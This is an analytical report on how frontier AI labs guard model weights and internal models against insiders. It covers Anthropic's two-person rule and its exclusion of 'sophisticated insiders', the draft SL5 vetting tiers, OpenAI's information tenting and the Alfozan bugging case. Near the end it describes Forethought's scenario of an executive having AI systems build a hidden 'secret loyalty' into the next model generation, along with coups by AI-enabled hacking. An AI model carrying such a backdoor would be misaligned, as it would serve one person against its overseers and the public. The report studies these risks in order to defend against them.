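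Under the rule Alexander announced in 2013, a second NSA administrator was supposed to be present while the first one worked. Anthropic's second person approves access in advance, and nothing in the company's description requires them to watch what happens next. An employee with a believable reason could get approval for one task and attempt another, and Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch that. The description also omits who picks the second person, how many people can approve requests, and how often they refuse, so outsiders can't estimate how much the rule reduces the risk.

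Anthropic also limits outbound data, a separate barrier that two corrupt employees would still have to get past. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them out would take less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. In 2025 the company called its limits preliminary and expected them to become strict enough over time to make an unnoticed theft very difficult.

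Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and used Claude to help review routine changes. In all, it introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs. Outside auditors had checked the early design and suggested improvements, but the ASL-3 report doesn't include their findings. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, so some ways around the controls existed when the standard took effect.

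### Which insiders the standard left out

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. The change extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to every "sophisticated insider," meaning anyone who has or can request access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 security must still stop the remaining insiders, who are classed as "basic."

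Anthropic's standard therefore doesn't commit it to stopping theft by the people who go through the two-person procedure to reach the weights. The procedure may well stop many of them, but Anthropic could meet the standard even if one of them had a realistic way to steal a model.

Critics objected that sophisticated insiders could be a large share of the technical staff. The policy doesn't define "systems that process model weights," and Anthropic didn't say how many employees count as sophisticated insiders. If the phrase covers any system that lets a researcher do more with a model than send it questions, most of the company's researchers might count. Some critics also pointed to employees of the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models, who could number in the hundreds. Anthropic requires these companies to have their own insider protections and approval controls.

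Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic had loosened the requirement just before the company had to meet it, and they suspected that its security hadn't been good enough for the old version. They had no proof, and they acknowledged that the company might have complied through temporary measures that were too costly to keep up.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave two reasons for it. ASL-3 was meant to stop amateurs from using a model to make weapons, and the company thought few amateurs would get a model through theft. The policy also had a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but Anthropic argued that the dangers there didn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

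The first reason is fairly convincing for a model like Claude Opus 4. An employee who risks prison to steal weights is more likely to sell them to a company or a government than to give them to an amateur. But a stolen model could spread from its first buyer to many others. The second reason is weaker, because a rival who stole a model that does AI research could use it to catch up while taking fewer precautions than the lab that built it. Critics made this argument and added that ASL-3 would have to protect every model up to the next threshold, including some far more useful for research than Claude Opus 4. One critic still thought the looser standard was defensible for the weapons risk alone.

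ASL-3 still promised strong protection against organized criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Critics also doubted that Anthropic could stop a criminal with an engineer's login if it didn't claim to stop the engineer. The two-person rule partly addresses this concern, because a hacker with one stolen account still needs a physical key and a second person's approval. Unlike the hacker, a real employee has her own key, knows which colleagues approve requests without reading them, and can describe a task that sounds like her normal work.

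The critics also explained why a lab might not want to include these employees. To be secure against its own researchers, a lab might have to disconnect its offices and data centers from the internet and have a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands that anyone runs on the weights. These measures would slow research considerably. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 measures, it promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats" but didn't set a date.

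### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version requires the company to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. The rewrite didn't close the gap, as the company's statement that month about sophisticated insiders shows.

In the breach that Anthropic confirmed in April, contractors for data-labeling vendors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. The breach didn't involve the model's weights. The flaw they exploited stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it exposed the model without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, The Next Web reports.

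*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP story published by Daily Sabah in April, appears to describe the same breach. It cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum reached the model through Anthropic's system for outside vendors, partly with access that one of them had as a contractor's employee. A two-person rule for weights would not prevent this, because the forum members could use the model without copying it.

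Anthropic gave details of the breach in a risk report. The report was 186 pages long and was published on August 14, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On August 31 Anthropic described a security campaign that had begun in early April. The company had reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which is stricter than limiting its speed. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers had temporarily left model training to help.

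Having fewer people with standing access should reduce the risk from insiders, just as having fewer administrators would have at the NSA. But Anthropic did not say how many accounts had this access before or after the reduction. The NSA also reported a reduction, but auditors with access to the agency's records found that the numbers had gone up. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's claim is wrong, but outsiders cannot check it.

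Anthropic presented the campaign mainly as a defense against well-resourced attackers and its own AI agents. It said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls should help prevent accidents, but a determined employee might bypass them.

The August post also describes reviewers who approved too much. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in the tasks it trains its models on, and people decide whether each warning is justified. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the conditions under which a reviewer can dismiss a warning. People who approve access to model weights could make the same mistake when requests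 pile up.

### What other labs have promised

Other companies have published less about insiders. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also advises labs to monitor staff activity for unusual behavior and to divide duties so that no single person can affect a whole system. Companies decide for themselves whether to commit to these measures.

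*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the security commitments in these companies' policies as of December 2025. Some have changed since, including Anthropic's.

| Company | Published commitment on access to models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects weights from employees, except those who have or can request access to systems that process them |
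| OpenAI | Requires access management, secure development and auditing, among other practices, for models with "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends security levels 2 to 4, in line with a RAND scale that runs from 1 to 5 (the strictest), depending on what the model can do |
| Meta | Limits high-risk models to a core research team and critical-risk models to a small number of experts |
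| Microsoft | Protects high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and limits weights to core research, safety and security teams |
| Cohere | Gives staff access by role and only when they need it, with tighter limits on unreleased weights |
| Magic | Will divide up access to training systems, code and weights once its models show dangerous skills |
| G42 | At its top two levels, aims to resist attempts at theft that have state support |
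| Amazon | Will prevent unauthorized access to weights once a model crosses a danger threshold |

Microsoft's commitment on insiders is the broadest because it doesn't include Anthropic's exception. But Microsoft doesn't define an insider threat, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken its promise. Meta's limits would help if the "small number" is small enough, but Meta gives no figure. It also promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable." Anthropic received more criticism partly because it defined its exception precisely enough for people to object to it.

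In the passages that METR quotes, none of the other eight companies commits to a two-person rule. They may use one without promising to, since large technology companies often require a second engineer to approve sensitive changes. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but says the whole field must adopt that level. A lab that imposed such strict controls alone would slow its own research while its competitors carried on.

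## The SL5 standard's five tiers of staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts every job at a frontier AI lab into five tiers. It is version 0.1 of a standard for reaching Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025, wants frontier labs to be able to protect their models from the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. The draft standard is dated March 2026, and the web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 security controls and includes changes up to June 4.

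The SL5 standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion for one operation. It is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the nonprofit that hosted the group that wrote the standard, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that labs will probably reach that point before they reach SL5 unless they change course.

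About 100 specialists from labs, government and data-center companies worked on the technical side of the standard. The authors thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse the draft. Version 0.1 covers only preparations that take years, such as buildings, chips and vetting teams. A lab that had completed these preparations should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

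RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets an easier target than SL5. It lists 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, and a lab could put them in place in 6 to 12 months.

### What each tier involves

The draft calls its tiers Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A job's level depends on how much access it gives to "covered models" and to the systems that secure them. Covered models are those the lab has decided need SL5 protection. The lab reviews the level every year and whenever the job changes significantly.

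| Tier | Access | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Not defined | Disclosure form and deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | None |
| SenL-3 | Not defined | Disclosure form and deeper checks | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
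| SenL-4 | Not defined | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | More intensive | Acknowledging two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights | As for SenL-4, at minimum | Intensive monitoring of activity on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86," a company version of the government's clearance form, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. If the private form follows the original closely, even a recruiter in the bottom tier who never works with a model would have to disclose her debts, drug use and foreign relatives. The form doesn't appear in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the web edition of the same rule, so the group may have reconsidered it.

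Labs repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, the bottom tier, and every 13 months at SenL-5, which includes custodians of weights. Even the 18-month schedule is more than three times as frequent as the five-year reviews that the US government has mostly abandoned. Labs also run a new check when someone moves to a higher tier or the monitoring system issues a warning.

A team of security, legal and human resources staff would examine the warnings and could suspend someone's access. Human resources records matter because some insider crimes follow a long period of resentment or conflict with colleagues, which a scan of court and credit records wouldn't show.

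The draft leaves much of the detail to a separate SenL Framework Document from November 2025. It gives a web address for that document, but searches turned up no copy. Without it, outsiders can't tell which jobs belong in the middle three tiers, what would disqualify a candidate, or how long the restrictions last after a SenL-5 employee leaves.

The framework document also contains the safeguards for new hires who start work before their vetting is complete. These could matter a great deal, because the Pentagon's early checks have missed problems in people it later refused.

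### Red Zones and escorts

Under the draft, a lab would develop, train and use its protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Every machine and access point on that network must be inside a "Red Zone," which follows the government's construction rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. Red Zones are soundproofed and have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff can't use wireless devices there, and they enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Offices with no network path to protected information are "Black Zones."

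The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves," which are more isolated parts of the same network. Only approved and digitally signed code can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defenses fail, and larger transfers must use encrypted storage devices.

Only SenL-5 staff can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside repair workers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the lab logs what they do. Someone alone with the hardware could attach a device or tamper with a machine, and software permissions might not stop them. A second person makes this harder to do unnoticed.

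Operations on weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private vetting can't reliably detect sophisticated adversaries. Conversely, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), which covers the operators of the internet's master address key, warns that neglecting personnel security jeopardizes control by more than one person. Both points are right, since a second person cuts the risk of theft far more when corrupt staff are rare.

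Escorts and pairs also take up a lot of staff time. A Red Zone in use around the clock needs 336 hours of SenL-5 time a week, or more than eight full-time employees, without allowing for vacations.

A bigger difficulty is that ordinary research would also take place in Red Zones, so even a researcher who never accesses the weights would need SenL-5 status or an escort to work at her desk. If 500 researchers used the protected network, the lab could vet all of them to SenL-5, but then the top tier would no longer be a small group. If it vetted only 50, each would have to escort nine colleagues and would probably notice little of what those colleagues had on their screens.

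The web edition's screening rule mentions only unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, but the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone. The web edition's rule would affect fewer people, and the choice between the two could change the size of the top tier by hundreds. A later version will have to settle which rule applies.

### Where three employees might fit

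Because the draft defines access only for the top and bottom tiers, the placements here are illustrative.

A product engineer who builds the lab's phone app can work in a Black Zone and use the same models as customers. She would probably be SenL-1. She would move to a higher tier if her job later included changing the servers that run a covered model, even if she never asked to see the weights.

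An interpretability researcher studies how a model works internally, so she needs to examine its weights and what happens inside it as it runs. The draft puts this work in a Weight Enclave. She might be SenL-4 if custodians escorted her and took part in approving her work on the weights. If she had to come and go freely, she would need SenL-5.

Her work would also slow down. The draft bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so she couldn't type a command, look at the result and try something else. She would have to write each experiment outside the enclave, then wait for the lab to test and sign the code. If that took one working day, a series of 20 experiments, each depending on the last, would take at least four weeks. If each run took only a few minutes, she might have done the same series in an afternoon with interactive coding.

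A data-center technician who replaces failed chips in the enclave may never use a model, but he would still need SenL-5 to work there without an escort. He might therefore go through deeper vetting than many of the lab's researchers. An outside mechanic who comes twice a year could stay in a lower tier and work under escort.

### Government vetting or a private scheme

The SL5 Task Force is developing two ways to vet people for the most sensitive access. The first is a government partnership, in which federal investigators and adjudicators would vet staff under their existing powers. The group thinks this option would give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government to take part and may require new law. The second is the SenL scheme, which a lab could run by itself.

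Classified contracts would be one way to involve the government, since they would let a lab sponsor employees for clearances under the SEAD-4 guidelines. But this might not help with researchers whose own work isn't classified. It would also be slow, because an initial Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months on average.

Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as "inherently limited," but don't list what it would miss. The most important gap is probably information only governments have. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that an applicant has met a foreign spy several times. A government investigator might find that record, while a lab would see a clean criminal history, plausible answers on a form and friendly references. The lab would also have less power to make the applicant tell the truth.

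The government could fill part of this gap by sharing information with labs, which the Task Force says would greatly benefit its private scheme. But an agency might be unable to explain a warning without exposing its source. The lab would then have to decide whether to reject someone without seeing the evidence or giving that person a chance to respond to it.

The draft SL5 standard describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether it is strong enough for SL5. Government vetting wouldn't guarantee sufficient security either, since the spies Ames and Hanssen both passed it. The draft also allows a lab's own security chief to certify its Red Zones, but describes how much assurance this gives the lab as uncertain.

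The SL5 standard does not yet include a way to screen people who aren't US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent level. A lab can check someone who has always lived in Ohio against American court, credit and employment records. Someone who moved from Warsaw two years ago has most of her history in Poland, where the lab may not be able to get the same records. Accepting fewer records would make her vetting weaker, but insisting on the same ones may force the lab to exclude her because of where she used to live. A government partnership could make this worse, because security clearances are normally open only to US citizens.

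The SL5 standard also questions how much monitoring labs can do in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. The SL5 Task Force plans another version of the standard and guidance on implementing it, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS.

### Nevo's national program

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study that introduced the security levels, proposed that the White House coordinate a national effort to make SL5 possible. The effort would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations, and would include secure, government-owned data centers that companies would help run.

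Nevo argues that labs won't spend enough on security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals or sabotages its model, and it could fall behind if it spends heavily while its competitors don't. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also calls for the federal government to treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to companies.

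Nevo wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems, working with DCSA, which already investigates people for clearances. The process would have to balance security against fast hiring, though Nevo gives no target for how long a check should take. It might also require exceptions to employment law.

Nevo uses the nuclear industry as a precedent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) restricts who can enter nuclear power plants and requires criminal history checks for people with unescorted access. The precedent is useful because it shows that the government can require vetting at private companies. But nuclear plants need a federal license to operate, which gives the regulator strong power over them, while frontier labs don't need a license to train a model.

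Nevo also wants to protect employees. Labs and government agencies would agree on what staff should do if they notice suspicious activity or receive threats, and a few key people might eventually need special protection. This could give an engineer whose family is being threatened someone to tell before she gives in, which background checks can't do.

Finally, government teams would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't match. Some tests would give the attackers an insider's credentials. If a tester with a SenL-5 login could get the weights out, the lab would learn that its defenses relied too heavily on the honesty of its vetted staff.

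## OpenAI's move from open sharing to restricted projects

OpenAI began restricting access to its most sensitive projects before the SL5 Task Force published its tiers. Research information had been widely available inside the company, and some employees thought this was dangerous even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five people told Reuters, for a November 2026 investigation that NDTV republished, that these employees warned senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about the lab's technology relatively easily.

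### The 2023 intrusion and a memo about China

In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab." He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After an outsider hacked into OpenAI that year and took details about GPT-4, Aschenbrenner shared his memo with some board members.

OpenAI said the hacker had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. That is much less serious than losing code or weights, but it means staff were discussing GPT-4, in enough detail to be worth stealing, where every employee could read the messages. A thief could have seen the same channels with any employee's login, not just a senior researcher's.

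OpenAI has described much tighter controls on its weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists temporary permissions for researchers, limits on outgoing traffic, and approval from more than one person for access to unreleased weights. The approval requirement is a form of the two-person rule, although the commitments METR quotes don't include one. None of these controls would stop someone from reading about a training method in a chat channel.

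### Information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a system called "information tenting." According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff formally "read in" to a project, as with a government compartment, could see its material or discuss it. OpenAI applied the system to o1, a model it developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the restrictions kept code, data and conversations within the team.

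Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company also limited where staff could discuss sensitive work. It installed fingerprint scanners, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and required approval for internet connections. In October 2024 it had hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the software company Palantir, to run information security.

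City AM reports that the effort had been under way for months but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "distillation," which means training one model on another's answers. Tenting would do little to prevent distillation, because a competitor can collect answers from a product sold to the public. It is more useful against a hacker who gets into one employee's account or an employee who leaves for a competitor, since neither can pass on what the employee never saw. OpenAI said that no particular breach had prompted the changes.

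### The shared code repository

Tenting covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own jobs. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain model weights or the critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts could be true if the most valuable projects are well protected but an ordinary engineer can still learn a lot about the rest.

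The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search that much code quickly. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. A shared repository makes even an honest employee's account valuable to outsiders, as the shared Slack channels did in 2023.

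In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, a source told Reuters. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes what appears to be the same effort. The company declared an internal "code red," mobilized more than 250 people, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. On November 2, after Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced it was planning another security sprint, with a firm called Cathedral Systems. Days earlier, Cathedral had said it hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details.

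These sprints mostly target software flaws, so they would do less against an employee who misuses permissions that work as intended. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that, as part of the program, the company also uses AI to find accounts with more privileges than they need. Removing those privileges is a need-to-know measure that limits what a dishonest employee or a hacker can take.

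### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The charge concerns a recording device in an executive conference room, according to the US Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He faces one count under the Wiretap Act, which bans secretly intercepting conversations, and up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims remain allegations.

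*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's account. Around mid-August, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI tool for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a recorder that starts when people speak and how to encrypt its memory card. The complaint doesn't charge his wife. Office cameras placed Alfozan near the conference room on 10 days in September, but the room itself had no camera.

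OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, about two days after investigators believe Alfozan installed it. It was a thumb-sized circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The same model sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 the camera allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second board.

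CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes an 11-page memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. They alleged that his phone held photographs of another hidden recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms. They also alleged that he had exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly agreed but said he wouldn't leave until his stock vested. According to a court filing cited by Reuters, Alfozan also used the staff AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to ask which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

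Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, said the allegations seemed "wholly out of character." In a statement to The National, he stressed that the government had charged his client under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026). He also objected to the attention paid to Alfozan's birthplace, which he said "is not evidence of anything."

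Alfozan's lawyers have offered innocent explanations for some of the other evidence. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, but they said he was about to start parental leave and had made 20 round trips there in five years. They said the electronics that agents found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. At the October 19 hearing, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate had offered to put up his full bond, and Tse questioned whether Alfozan would then be risking anything.

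A month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 24 Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. Prosecutors had opposed the release, arguing that the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

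At the November hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI. He also said Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Engineers can have such material for legitimate reasons, and prosecutors haven't charged him with stealing it. His current lawyer, David Rizk, said most if not all of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

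### What could have caught the alleged conduct

Even if the allegations are true, a criminal records check in July 2025 would have found nothing, because Alfozan had no criminal record. He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had spent five years as an engineer at Meta. A clearance-style form would also have covered foreign contacts and business interests. His online profile listed him as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, so a recruiter might have found that tie without a form.

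But such a tie is very weak evidence that someone will record his colleagues. Mint reports that OpenAI and its rivals employ large numbers of foreign nationals. Many of them will have relatives, friends or investments abroad, and a lab couldn't refuse them all. Alfozan, who wasn't yet a US citizen, couldn't get a government clearance.

Checks after hiring might have worked better. The draft SL5 standard would require staff in its upper three tiers to report foreign contacts, which could have covered the royal's alleged offers. But Alfozan might not have reported them, and a lab can't read private WhatsApp messages. He also worked on the product team, so the draft might have put him in a lower tier without that duty. Continuous vetting of court and credit records would probably have produced no alert.

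Prompts to the staff AI tool were the earliest practical warning, about six weeks before the recorder appeared. Under a need-to-know rule, the tool could have withheld details of executives' meetings from an engineer who had no part in them and alerted the security team. Alerts on every question about room sizes would overwhelm the team, but questions about where executives meet partners, combined with searches for who would see Saudi ministers, are much rarer. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anyone had noticed the prompts before staff found the device, and the company hadn't answered when her story was published.

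By September, the simplest protection would have been a conference room door that opened only for people on a list. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but that rule didn't keep others out when it was empty. A two-person rule at the door would also have made it hard to reach behind the television unnoticed. The SL5 draft requires two people in its Red Zones, but it defines those zones by the computers inside them. A conference room with no link to the protected network might therefore count as an ordinary office, even if executives discuss the lab's most valuable research there.

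Tenting wouldn't have helped once the recorder was in place. It controls who may join a conversation, but a hidden microphone picks up the conversation even if everyone in the room has permission to be there.

OpenAI's staff found the device after only two days, and the company used camera footage and AI to identify who had left it. The company said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The dozens of recordings could all come from those two days if the device started a new file whenever someone spoke, but they could also come from earlier meetings, when nobody knew that a recorder was running.

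### Speed, openness and security

Several former employees told Reuters that the October discovery hadn't surprised them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Some employees who had raised concerns with management concluded that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

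OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, answered that the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and governments. She said its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job." The discovery of the recorder supports her claim to some extent. But three people told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests new models. The company replied that it now reviews them regularly, which doesn't contradict their account of the past.

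The critics' case rests mostly on anonymous recollections, and people who lost an argument with management may give a biased account of it. Still, their case is consistent with OpenAI's decision in August to take a quarter of its production engineers off their usual jobs, which would have been less necessary if the company had kept up with its security work. But AI models had also become much better at finding flaws, so even a careful company might have needed to catch up.

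The argument for openness is that research depends on chance exchanges. The field grew out of universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Suppose a team is stuck, and each of a lab's 1,000 researchers has a 1 in 500 chance of knowing the answer. The chance that at least one of them knows is 86% if the team can ask everyone, but only about 10% if it can ask just 50 people.

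Sharing a secret with fewer people also makes it safer. If each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, shrinking the group from 1,000 to 50 reduces the chance that at least one corrupt person knows the secret from 63% to 5%. A lab can do better than this example suggests by choosing the 50 people most likely to help. It will still miss the colleague in another department who has solved a similar problem, because neither side knows enough to ask the other.

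There is little evidence on whether tenting slowed OpenAI. City AM reports that it frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no figures. OpenAI completed o1 under these restrictions, so a tented team can produce an important model. Nobody can tell from that one project whether an open team would have finished sooner, or whether other teams lost time because they couldn't see how o1 worked.

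## Limits on which staff may use an internal model

Information tenting limits who may know about a project. A lab also has to decide who may use a finished internal model, and for what, because an employee can do serious harm with the model without learning any secrets or copying any files.

### Misuse that leaves the weights in place

An engineer who asks an internal model to write software that breaks into a hospital's network needs to take away only the answer, and 5,000 words of text take up about 30 kilobytes. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte model to 23 days, but that answer would get out in about 0.03 seconds. A two-person rule for weights doesn't help either, as with the Mythos Preview breach. Someone who wants help with a weapon can get past both controls in the same way.

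An employee could also use one model to corrupt the next. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how this might happen once AI systems do most of a lab's research. An executive could tell these systems to build a "secret loyalty" into the next generation, a hidden tendency to serve him regardless of its official instructions. Few human researchers would be left to refuse the order or tell anyone about it. If the armed forces later adopted the new model, he might be able to use it for his own purposes.

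Forethought's larger worry is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, for example by hacking military systems. In 2025 it judged AI too weak to help much with that. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos Preview makes a coup by hacking look like a near-term threat. It points out that past coups have succeeded with good timing and very few soldiers when the plotters could keep other forces out of their way. But the tests it cites show only that the model can find and exploit software flaws, and seizing and holding a capital would take much more than that.

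Labs were slow to write rules for harm that happens before a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized company policies for concentrating on tests before public release, an approach that suits products whose main risk is to the customer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as an exception among lab policies but identifies two gaps: a lab might never test a version that it makes only for internal research, and a model can be more dangerous than anything on sale without reaching the Critical level.

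### A graded scheme

Published proposals include most parts of a system that would sort staff into tiers by what they may do with a model. The table combines these parts for a hypothetical lab, with illustrative time limits.

| Use of the model | Who may do it | Approval | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work with safeguards on | Staff whose jobs need the model | None for each query | The lab logs every query and scans the logs automatically |
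| Work with one safeguard off | Members of a named project | One person outside the team, for 14 days | Reviewers also read a sample of sessions |
| Work with an unsafeguarded model | A few named testers | Two people outside the team, for 3 days | Reviewers read every session that the scan flags |
| Large agent runs and retraining | Members of a named project | A separate approval for each run, with more approvers for larger runs | Monitors watch the run and can pause it |

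The default comes from Forethought, which wants labs to train models to refuse help with breaking the law, getting around a lab's security or inserting secret loyalties. It suggests that people use models without these guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors them, or only with several people's permission. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, is the source of the expiry dates. It proposes need-to-know tiers with authorization tokens (digital passes) that expire after a set time. It also recommends background checks and clearances, so a lab could require deeper vetting for the lower rows of the table. Export rules may add limits based on nationality.

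A tester who has to find out whether a new model can plan a cyberattack might get a 14-day pass that turns off the cyber safeguard but leaves the biological one on. If she asks how to grow a dangerous virus during that time, the model should still refuse, and a reviewer should see that the question has nothing to do with her project. To extend the pass, she has to explain why she needs more time. Without an expiry date, she might keep the permission for years after moving to another team.

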